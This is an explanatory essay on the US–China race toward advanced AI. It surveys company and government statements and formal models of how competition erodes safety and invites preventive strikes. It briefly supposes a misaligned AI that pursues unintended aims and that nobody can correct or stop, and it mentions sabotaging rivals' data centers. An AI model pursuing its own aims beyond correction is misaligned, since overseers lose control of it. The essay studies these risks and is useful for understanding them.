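# The race to build advanced AI, and why competitors consider striking first

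## What the race to advanced AI is and who is in it

The race to advanced AI is a competition among companies and governments, chiefly American and Chinese, to build artificial intelligence that could give its owner great power over everyone else. The usual goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most economically and militarily important mental work at least as well as people. It is comparable to a remote colleague who can do the accounts, translate a contract and take over the delivery schedule. Superintelligence is a later stage, in which AI is far better than people at almost all mental tasks.

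The boundary of what counts as AGI is unclear. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the RAND Corporation (an American research institute) and the University of Pennsylvania, lets each contributor define both AGI and "racing". This matters because a government that cannot say what counts as AGI cannot tell how close its rival is to building it. Sarah Kreps, one of the contributors, thinks this uncertainty is more dangerous than AGI itself.

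Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) write in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that coming first might bring new markets, military strength, leverage over other states and influence over technical standards. A first-mover advantage is whatever the first to build a technology gains over the second, and it may be small or short-lived. In the extreme case it is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. A grocer who buys the only wholesale warehouse in a valley has something like it, because the other grocers must pay whatever price the owner sets, and the owner can cut off anyone who starts building a second warehouse. Whether AI could ever give a state such an advantage is one of the most disputed points in the subject.

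### The companies

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic lead among American companies, and others, including Meta and Microsoft, also develop models. *Our Principles*, published by OpenAI in April 2026, states the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. In it, OpenAI also warns that a few companies controlling superintelligence could come to hold power over the future, and says it would rather put general AI into as many hands as possible. Euronews, in *OpenAI just changed its principles* (2026), compared the document with the company's 2018 principles and found AGI much less prominent. OpenAI's goals remain ambitious, though. In *Built for broad benefit*, it lists an automated AI researcher among its three main goals and expects that AI systems may do a significant fraction of its research by March 2028.

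Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis stopped running it in August 2026 to work on what Google, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, calls "strategic and global AGI matters". The new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said the laboratory's mission was to build AI "responsibly to benefit humanity" and that it had to operate with "absolute intention and velocity", as Axios reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded and which makes the Claude models, says its purpose is to help the world come safely through the arrival of transformative AI. Each of these companies says, roughly, that AGI will do great good and that it is a suitable company to build it, and none says it is racing to rule others.

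The best-known Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai. The *China Bulletin* (2026) of the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, records accusations that several of them rely on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's stronger one. China's foreign ministry dismissed as "utterly groundless" American charges that Chinese developers had taken AI laboratories' intellectual property, according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). Either way, these firms are serious competitors. In March 2026, Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 highest-scoring language models on one index cited in Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026).

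### The governments

The bluntest American statement is a January 2026 memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). In it Pete Hegseth, head of the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), set the goal of "Military AI Dominance". He wrote that military AI would be "a race for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins", and told commanders to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, but in AI research it means the match between what a system pursues and what its developers intended.

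The phrase "the AI arms race" also appears in the memorandum, in a passage about software components that the department can swap out quickly. That passage is typical of the document, which does not mention AGI. The race Hegseth describes is to give soldiers models that companies have already built, faster than an enemy can adapt.

Other American statements are broader. Hegseth quotes an executive order in which President Trump made it policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI generally. AFP's *Trump launches 'Genesis Mission' to speed AI-driven research* (2025) reports that Trump compared the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up science with AI, to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global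 AI contest* (2026), an article that Senator Jim Banks's office posted. But Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads two presidential directives from the same month as a turn toward more custody over the strongest models.

Xi Jinping presented China's position on AI to foreign leaders in Shanghai in July 2026. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's official account, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), he called for open source and shared development, and asked countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control". He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", which seems to be a complaint about American trade restrictions, although the account names no country. A month later, in *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, Sun (2026), the ministry's coordinator for AI, gave the national goal as a "smart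 economy and smart society by 2035" and warned against letting a few countries or companies monopolize AI.

Xi spoke differently at home. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's inner leadership, that China needed breakthroughs in basic theory and tools to "win superiority in the field of AI" and had to master high-end chips for itself (Xinhua's summary, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*, 2025). In its *15th Five-Year Plan*, which the National People's Congress approved in March 2026, China promises "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits and other technologies. The plan's entry on AI covers chips, software and research on how models reach decisions, while its entry on brain science includes "a brain-inspired general intelligence system". Janes, a defense publisher, describes the plan's military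 side as a transition to "intelligentised" warfare.

The companies talk about AGI, while the governments write in their main documents about dominance, self-reliance and putting AI to use. But the governments have started to adopt the laboratories' vocabulary. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Within about a week, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, with the vice president among its members, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

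### Two races and what joins them

Companies compete for customers, researchers and investment, and a company that loses may go bankrupt. A government can in principle hold all the companies in its territory to the same rules. States compete for security as well as wealth. A state that loses may fear invasion, and there is no higher authority to hold all states to the same rules.

According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), in September 2026 leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown for the sake of safety, but Trump refused because he sees AI leadership as a contest with China. Even if the companies had agreed to slow down, the race between states would have continued.

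Procurement is the most direct link between them. Hegseth's memorandum orders a schedule for the military to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. It also orders officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts within 180 days, so that companies cannot forbid lawful military uses. In June 2026 Trump signed another memorandum that calls for closer partnerships with AI companies and tells agencies to guard those companies' models and data centers against foreign adversaries, as GovExec reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). China's *15th Five-Year Plan* also promises more government procurement of "independently innovated products".

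Governments also use export controls to limit what a rival's companies can buy. The US restricts sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. According to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the US relaxed some of these rules in 2026, including those on Nvidia's H200 chip, but kept the strictest, while China suspended its own controls on rare earths and critical minerals until November. Chinese officials object that the American controls hold back their companies, as The Business Times reported in *'Under human control'* (2026). A Chinese laboratory's supply of computing power therefore depends on diplomacy, even if its own plans are commercial.

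How each side sees the other's firms also matters. The Five-Year Plan lists "leading science and technology enterprises" alongside the national laboratories as part of China's "national strategic science and technology forces". An American official could easily take that as proof that a Chinese start-up is a branch of the state. *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, published in The Cipher Brief, makes the claim outright: "China can put its tech sector to work for its military tomorrow."

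Chinese observers have similar evidence to draw on. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, citing American commentary, interprets Trump's June memorandum as intended to limit companies' freedom to interrupt or alter their models during national security missions. China's defense ministry had already responded to reports that the Pentagon was demanding unrestricted use of American companies' AI, warning of "technological runaway" unless people keep control of weapons, as Xinhua reported in *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026).

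Both pictures are exaggerated. The Fudan analysis itself mentions Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which would not have happened if the company were an obedient arm of the state. But military planners tend to prepare for the worst plausible case, in which every new commercial model is also a new weapon.

### The terms of the argument

International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which what one side does to feel safe makes the other side less safe. Parents who buy a heavy car to protect their children make the road more dangerous for the family in the small car, who then buy a heavy one too. Neither family wants to hurt anyone. Hegseth justified the January strategy this way, saying that America had been running a "peacetime science fair while our adversaries are running a wartime arms race", Lokmat Times reported. A Chinese general could use the same argument to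 justify Chinese spending.

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models of such a situation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would do better if they both cooperated than if they both defected. For example, the owners of two shops on the same street might both prefer to close on Sundays. But if one closes, the other can take all the Sunday trade by opening, and if one opens, the other loses customers by staying closed. So both open, and they pay Sunday wages without selling any more over the week than if both had closed.

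Cooperation is easier in a coordination game, where cooperating is best if the other player cooperates and defecting is best if the other defects. Two friends would enjoy a concert together, but each would rather stay at home than go alone. They will both go if each is confident that the other will. Confidence doesn't help the shopkeepers, because an owner who is sure that the shop opposite will close has even more reason to open.

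In the AI race, cooperating means going slowly enough to do the safety work, and defecting means rushing. Which game the competitors are playing depends on how they weigh winning against the risk of disaster. If a government would rush even when it knew its rival was holding back, trust alone cannot help, and an agreement needs penalties or some other change in the payoffs. If it would prefer to hold back too, inspection and reassurance might be enough.

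A competitor that fears losing can also attack its rival. An attack is preemptive if the attacker thinks the other side is about to attack, as when a boy sees a fist coming up and hits first. It is preventive if the attacker expects the rival to be much stronger later, as when a boy picks a fight in spring with a classmate who may intend no harm but will have outgrown him by autumn. Sabotaging a data center to stop a rival from building a more capable model would normally be preventive, and writers on AI worry most about this case. Some of them propose a system of deterrence based on the threat of such sabotage, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

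### The nuclear comparison

That name comes from the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan the following month. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. Each country then built hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles, largely because the other was doing so, and by the mid-1980s they had more than 60,000 warheads between them. As long as either side could hope to destroy the other's weapons before they were launched, any crisis gave both a reason to fire first.

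Mutual assured destruction (MAD) removed most of that reason. Under MAD, each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, so striking first gains nothing. MAD required weapons that would survive an attack, above all missiles on submarines that an enemy could not find. It also required that neither side have a defense good enough to stop retaliation, which is why the two governments signed a treaty limiting missile defenses in 1972. And each government had to believe that the other would know who had attacked it and would retaliate.

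Whether AI would undo this is disputed. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI would provide neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defense, because nobody could test either in advance and the other side could respond with decoys and other delivery systems. Karl Mueller, in the same volume, points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that thinks its rival is about to become safe from retaliation may attack even if engineers would consider that fear unfounded.

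MAD also relied on warheads having no aims of their own, which was so obvious that strategists seldom mentioned it. A warhead stays in its silo until someone launches it, and it works equally well for whoever holds the codes. Advanced AI may have aims of its own, which adds a third question to the two that the nuclear race already raised. The first two are why competitors race when all of them would be safer if all went more slowly, and why one that expects to lose would strike first. The third is what happens to those answers if a state could win the race and end up with a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers never intended and that nobody can any longer correct or stop.

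## How competition pushes safety down in formal models

Economists and philosophers have built formal models of this race to work out how much safety competitors would give up to win it and whether a greater danger would make them stop. The models leave out nearly everything about real companies and governments, which makes it possible to see exactly which assumption a conclusion depends on. The numbers below only illustrate how the formulas behave, since nobody has measured the hostility between two laboratories or reliably estimated how much harm a catastrophe would do.

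### How a small lead becomes a large risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the best-known model, in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and picks a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

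A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out teams so hostile that they would prefer the disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader wins with safety s, the follower's expected payoff is (1 − e)s. To overtake, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would make its expected payoff about s − Δ. It gains nothing by overtaking if s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, the highest safety level at which the follower has no reason to overtake. If the lead is larger than e, the leader can choose complete safety.

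With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. With enmity of 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. The leader is equally capable in both cases, but it takes more risk in the more hostile race because its rival would take more risk to avoid losing.

To see what more teams and more information do, Armstrong and colleagues let capabilities fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. A high µ means that skill matters much more than skimping. With µ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

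| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Risk in this model is always lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. When all capabilities are public, the winner takes risks if the two best teams are close in capability, which happens more often. Public knowledge is therefore usually more dangerous than private knowledge, but with two teams, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 42% with public knowledge and 56% with private. Extra teams also usually add risk, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a weak winner becomes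 less likely. At µ = 10 and e = 1, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a newer paper, supports the more common worry that more competitors means less safety. In its model, firms share a fixed pool of resources, and dividing the pool among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed.

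### When holding back can be stable

In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, two countries choose only whether to hurry, a choice Armstrong's teams do not have. Each picks baseline or accelerated development without knowing the other's choice. The country that reaches AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which covers misuse, war between great powers and loss of control.

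A country whose rival stays at baseline can expect 0.5A + 0.5B by staying there too. By accelerating it can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. The second amount minus the first is (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. So accelerating pays if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is the extra chance of winning multiplied by what winning adds. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, it comes to 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. The whole game then looks like this:

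| Choices | Expected payoff | With c = 1 | With c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay at baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | 6 | 6 |
| Own country accelerates alone | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Rival accelerates alone | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Both accelerate | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 5 | 3 |

When c = 1, a country does better by accelerating whether its rival holds back (6.6 against 6) or accelerates (5 against 3.4). This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both countries end up with 5 when they could have had 6 by holding back. When c = 3, a country does better by holding back if its rival does (6 against 4.6), but by accelerating if it expects its rival to accelerate (3 against 1.4). This is a coordination game, in which the larger catastrophe makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

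*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay, reaches a similar result with a simpler choice between building superintelligence and not building it. If doom would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a 10% chance of doom is enough to turn the race into a coordination game. How bad it would be to lose does not affect that figure, whereas in the RAND model a worse second place (a lower B) strengthens the temptation to accelerate. This is because mutual restraint in the essay means that nobody builds superintelligence and so nobody loses, while in the RAND model both countries keep building at a slower pace and one of them still comes second. Fear of losing therefore works against an agreement to slow down, whereas an agreement to stop would remove that fear, at least for as long as it held.

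Abraham and colleagues also treat the prize and the cost as separate, so the winner of a reckless race still collects A, but misaligned AI might leave no prize to collect. Suppose acceleration has no other cost but some chance of wiping out both A and B. With the same numbers, accelerating alone is worth 7.6 if all goes well. A 21% chance of losing everything reduces that to 6, which is what each would get if both held back. A government will therefore be harder to restrain the more confident it is that it can control whatever it builds.

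The two shopkeepers who both open on Sundays could both stay closed instead, because they face each other every week. The models above leave out this repetition. Each shopkeeper can stay closed as long as the other does, and threaten to open every Sunday from then on after the first betrayal. Such threats can sustain cooperation when the game has no known end and the players care enough about the future.

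AGI arrives only once, which weakens the threat of punishment. In the repeated version of the RAND model, each round has a probability p that AGI does not arrive, in which case the countries collect ordinary returns from their AI and play again. Otherwise AGI arrives and the game ends, so a country that accelerates in that round is never punished.

For countries that stick to one policy throughout, restraint is stable if

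((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F,

where C is a country's return per round when both hold back and F is its return from accelerating alone. With c = 1, the middle bracket is 0.6. If there is a 90% chance that AGI will not arrive this round, restraint needs to earn only about 0.07 more per round than acceleration. At 50% it needs to earn 0.6 more, and at 10% it needs 5.4. Cooperation is thus easiest while AGI looks distant. Even the smallest of those margins may be too much to hope for, because a country that moves faster usually has better products to sell in the meantime. A threat to accelerate forever relaxes the condition, since C then has to beat only what the two would earn by racing together, but this too works only if p is high enough.

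### A catastrophe that cancels out

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, denies that a larger catastrophe helps. In this model, revised in May 2026, two players are already racing, and each must decide whether to deploy AGI first or let the other do so. V is the economic value of the AGI, π the probability that it is safe, and I the cost of deploying it. S is the share of the value that goes to the follower, and D is the loss that each player suffers if the AGI is misaligned. The payoffs are:

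Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The term (1 − π)D appears in the payoffs for both leading and following, so it cancels when a player compares the two. The player prefers to lead whenever V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)π), which Tan calls the preemption threshold. A player comparing deployment with a world in which nobody deploys would need V to be greater than the survival threshold, (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which still includes D.

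Two treasure hunters in a cave face the same choice if they know that lifting the golden idol may bring down the roof. A hunter who is sure the other is about to grab it has no reason to hold back, because a collapse would hit both of them no matter who lifts it.

Take S = 0, so that the winner gets everything, with I = 1 and π = 0.5.

| Loss from catastrophe, D | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold | Gap |
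|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| 20 | 2 | 22 | 20 |

Tan calls the gap the "suicide region". If V = 5 and D = 10, the leader expects −3.5 and the follower −5, so each would rather lead, although both would be better off if neither deployed. Doubling D changes the outcomes to −8.5 and −10. Leading is still better by 1.5, but the range of values at which players deploy at an expected loss doubles. (Tan's formal proposition about this range has the wrong sign because it subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order, but the thresholds are correct.) Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find something similar with a different model. Above a critical market size, firms in their model race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

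In Tan's account, nuclear deterrence works differently. Here π is the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's whole arsenal. A country that waits keeps the peace and receives 0, so it strikes only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With the same numbers, that threshold is 12 when D = 10 and 22 when D = 20. A more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive because a country can avoid the war by waiting, whereas waiting in the AI race only leaves the decision to the rival.

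The contrast rests partly on what Tan assumes about the other side. A nuclear power that waits is also destroyed if its enemy strikes anyway. Tan can set the value of waiting at 0 only because the threat of retaliation has already stopped the enemy. A developer has nothing comparable to threaten once its rival's AGI works. But a rival that deploys in the suicide region also leaves itself worse off than if neither had deployed. A rival that understands this danger has a reason to hold back that Tan's comparison leaves out.

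The cancellation also requires both players' AI to be equally safe. If a player thinks its own AI is safe with probability π(self) and the rival's with a lower probability π(rival), then leading has an additional benefit of D × (π(self) − π(rival)), which Tan calls the saviour premium. Suppose these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4. When D = 10, the premium is 1, which offsets the whole cost of deployment and lowers the preemption threshold from 2 to 0. When D = 20, the threshold is −2, so the player would deploy an AGI with negative value to keep the rival from going first. Greater fear of catastrophe therefore makes a player that believes its AI is safer more willing to rush. Both players can reason this way at once, though at most one of them can be right about being safer.

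Tan concludes that a "warning shot", an AI accident short of catastrophe, would not slow the race by itself and might speed it up among players who trust their own precautions. This conclusion is too strong, because an accident could also convince both sides that their AI is less likely to work safely. That would lower π, which does not cancel out of the preemption threshold. If π fell from 0.5 to 0.25 for both, the threshold would double from 2 to 4, because seizing the prize is worth less to each side when it is less likely to enjoy it.

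### Does a larger catastrophe restrain racers?

Tan attributes the disagreement with the RAND model to timing. Abraham and colleagues describe countries that can still choose whether to race, while Tan describes players who are already racing and assume their rival will continue.

The two models agree when the rival behaves the same way in both. In the RAND table, a country whose rival accelerates bears the loss c whether or not it accelerates too. Raising c from 3 to 300 would still leave acceleration better by 1.6, because c cancels out, as the catastrophe does in Tan's model. Conversely, if both players in Tan's model can hold off deploying while they improve safety, a larger catastrophe gives them more reason to wait. Tan has safety grow with research time, so that if a given period of research yields π = 0.5, twice that period yields 0.75. Suppose both players wait for the longer period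 and then have an even chance of going first, while V stays at 5. When D = 10, each can expect about −1.1 by waiting, against −3.5 by deploying now. When D = 20, the figures are −3.6 and −8.5. With no catastrophe at all, deploying now would be slightly better (1.5 against 1.4).

There is an argument for Tan's assumption, however. The wait must end at some point, and shortly before it does, each player can gain by deploying a day early instead of taking an even chance of coming second. A player who expects this from the other will want to move a day earlier still, and so on back to the preemption threshold. Reliable monitoring would not completely solve this. Tan notes that it would let both sides relax while neither could deploy, but they would also know exactly when that had changed and they had reason to panic.

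This unraveling depends on one side being able to settle the race with a single act before the other can respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. If the hazard, roughly the rate at which disaster threatens racing firms, is below (1 − g)(α − β), no agreement to keep pace with safety is stable. Between that level and (1 − g)α, both racing and restraint can be stable. Above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is no longer stable.

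With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off if both paced themselves. But in one worked case, a leader whose rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races too, so both firms keep racing if each expects the other to. Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never will, because only the more advanced firm creates the danger, and its pause removes the danger for a while. Players in Tan's model cannot remove the risk this way.

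These results favor the RAND view, but part of the apparent disagreement arises because the researchers change different things. Fudenberg and Koh increase the likelihood of disaster in their model, whereas Tan increases its severity. Tan's formula also already allows likelihood to matter somewhat.

Restraint depends on how soon each firm learns what the others are doing. If firms can hide their progress until they release a product, a longer delay makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rivals react. Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals increased the danger, but in their model each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot respond to the others. Learning that a rival is close behind can then only push the leader to cut safety. Firms that can respond to each other can use the same knowledge to reward restraint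 and punish cheating.

Trust has a similar effect. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, firms may stop development for good, and when the risk is high, each wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each firm thinks its rival is too likely to be the kind that never stops, every equilibrium of the model's simplest version ends in disaster. When news arrives slowly, the result is much the same, because endless racing becomes self-enforcing. Tan's assumption that the rival will deploy anyway can therefore be true because both sides believe it.

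The model assumes that both sides suffer equally, but relaxing that assumption changes little by itself. If China dreaded the catastrophe twice as much as the United States did, each country's own loss would still cancel when it compared leading with following, because it would suffer that loss either way. The cancellation fails only if going first changes a player's own loss. If the leader loses 10 and the follower 6, perhaps because the disaster starts in the leader's own data centers, the preemption threshold rises from 2 to 6.

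*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) models a race in which the loss is not shared at all, so the payoff to a safe player facing an unsafe one doesn't fall as the risk rises. If players must choose to be always safe or always unsafe, only unsafe play is stable while the maximum risk is below about 52%, and only safe play is stable above about 92%. Between those levels, either is stable. Higher risk deters unsafe play in this game because players can avoid the loss by playing safe.

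The threat of a larger shared catastrophe can restrain racers who expect their rival to hold back and would find out in time if it did not. It does little to restrain racers who are sure their rival will go ahead, and it speeds up those who think their rival is more careless than they are. Companies and governments that cannot see into each other's laboratories resemble Tan's players more than the RAND table suggests, but that could change.

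### Changing the payoffs

Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, so he proposes changing what the players stand to gain and lose. One way is to make the leader alone liable for deploying an unsafe AGI. Because only the leader bears this penalty, it does not cancel out. With D = 10, a liability of 20 raises the preemption threshold from 2 to 22, the value at which deployment would be worthwhile for both players taken together. The liability has to be 2D because the leader's deployment puts both players at risk of ruin.

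Nobody would be left to collect damages after a true catastrophe, so the developer would have to deposit the money in advance and lose it for deploying without an independent safety certificate. Tan admits that no company or state could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. Smaller sums would still help, and a liability of 4 would raise the threshold to 6. The amounts needed might also be lower than Tan calculates. In the formula, the leader pays only if the AGI turns out to be misaligned, but under the proposal, any developer that deploys without a certificate loses the deposit whether or not the AGI is misaligned. A certain loss of 10 would have the same effect as a liability of 20 under the formula.

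The other way is to share the prize. With D = 10, giving the follower about 45% of the value also raises the preemption threshold to 22. At 50%, there is no reason to go first. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies this idea to Armstrong's model by having every firm promise part of any enormous AI profits to good causes. This reduces enmity because losing matters less when the winner keeps less. If firms pledge half the prize to causes whose success they would mind only 20% as much as a disaster, then with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72. The leader's expected payoff also rises from 0.4 to 0.65, even after it gives away half its winnings.

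Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much the contest for the prize and the danger to others each contribute to the speed of a race. In the model, three laboratories race through the last stage of AI development in 18 months, but would take 69 under a common rule. The chance of catastrophe is 75% in the race and 4.1% under the rule. Removing the contest first closes more than nine tenths of that gap. The contest explains less if the danger to others is removed first, and its average share over the two orders is 65%. The 75% is an input that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan lowers it to 25%, the contest's average share falls to 44%. Sharing the prize would address the contest and liability would address the danger, so neither would be enough alone. One laboratory slowing down by itself would not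 be enough either, because its rivals would only partly follow.

Prize-sharing, unlike liability paid in advance, requires the winner to hand over its winnings after the race, when it might be strong enough to refuse. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with such profits could gain the power to disrupt the courts meant to enforce its promise. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would face no court. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which an actor cannot make a promise that it will still have an interest in keeping once it has grown stronger. A rival that cannot trust the promise may look for other ways to avoid second place, including an attack.

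## Why a competitor may want to attack before a rival finishes

Attacks are expensive and may fail, so a government that could get most of what it wants by bargaining should normally bargain. But it may attack preemptively if it fears being struck, or preventively if it fears its own decline.

### Fear of a surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), imagined a homeowner who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the homeowner may shoot in self-defense for fear that the burglar will shoot first, and the burglar, who can guess this, may shoot for the same reason.

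Suppose two countries can each hold back or strike, with these payoffs, which have the same proportions as Schelling's own:

| | Rival holds | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 3 | 0 |
| Strike | 2 | 1 |

Both countries prefer peace to any other outcome. If p is the probability that the rival holds off, holding off is worth 3p on average, and striking is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding off is therefore better only if p exceeds 50%. If a better surprise weapon raises the payoff for striking an unprepared rival from 2 to 2.5, striking is worth 1 + 1.5p, and p must exceed two thirds for holding off to be better. A country that is 60% sure its rival will hold off should now attack, even though both still prefer peace.

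A country that is protected against a first strike can hold back with less confidence that its rival will do the same. If the country that suffers the first blow keeps a payoff of 0.8 instead of 0, it can reasonably hold back even if it thinks its rival is only 17% likely to do so. Missile submarines had this effect in the Cold War.

Schelling found that between cool-headed players, such fears do not escalate from a small suspicion into a war. He gave each side a known probability of attacking by mistake or out of irrationality. With the payoffs in the table, a 20% chance on each side changes neither side's decision, because both can see that holding back is still better. But once the chance for either side passes 50%, war is certain. The steadier country attacks to protect itself, and the erratic one, expecting this, attacks too.

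Each side's fear of attack increases the other's if people shoot out of nervousness or governments rely on imperfect warnings. A government has to decide how much evidence of an attack to demand before it responds. If it demands less, it is less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to go to war over a false alarm. Its rival then faces a greater risk of a mistaken attack and has reason to demand less evidence too. Agencies watching a rival's data centers would have the same problem, because training a commercial model and training a cyberweapon may look much alike from outside.

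Schelling suggests that a country may gain by visibly weakening its own ability to attack by surprise, or even by paying to improve its rival's warning system. Similarly, two partners who share a vault but distrust each other will each want a padlock on it. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they cannot do business.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, doubts that this kind of fear often causes wars by itself. He argues that if both countries like peace best, they should be able to reach it by talking. Talking is less useful to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, even though both prefer peace to a gunfight. They have no sheriff to enforce a truce, and they cannot build trust through repeated dealings because whoever loses the first encounter dies.

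If striking first improves a country's chances enough, no peaceful division will satisfy both sides. Suppose two countries are dividing a prize worth 1, each would lose 0.1 by fighting whether or not it won, and whoever strikes first wins 70% of the time. Each can expect 0.6 from a surprise attack, so neither will accept less, but the prize is too small to give both 0.6. If striking first wins only 55% of the time, each would accept 0.45 and peace is possible. Fearon points out that even in July 1914, leaders did not think a first strike so valuable that war was unavoidable. In his view, a first-strike advantage more often contributes to war by narrowing the range of settlements both sides would accept in some other dispute.

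A gunslinger who shoots first can stop his opponent from shooting back. In the AI race, wrecking a rival's data center would normally leave the rival able to retaliate with missiles, and probably with hackers, so a country that expects sabotage gains little protection by striking first.

### Fear of the peace that follows

Fearon argues that because war destroys things the two sides could have divided, there is always some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. A rising country that doesn't want to be attacked while it is still weak should therefore offer its rival some concessions now and more later. But the rival has little reason to trust the promise of later concessions, because by then nobody will be able to enforce it. So the declining side may attack even if it doesn't expect to be attacked in the future, "because it fears the peace it will have to accept".

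Take two periods, with a prize of 1 in each. A war costs each side 0.1, and the winner takes every prize from then on. The declining side has a 0.8 chance of winning a war now, but only a 0.2 chance in the second period. Its choices are:

War now: (0.8 × 2) − 0.1 = 1.5

Best peace: 1 + (0.2 − 0.1) = 1.1

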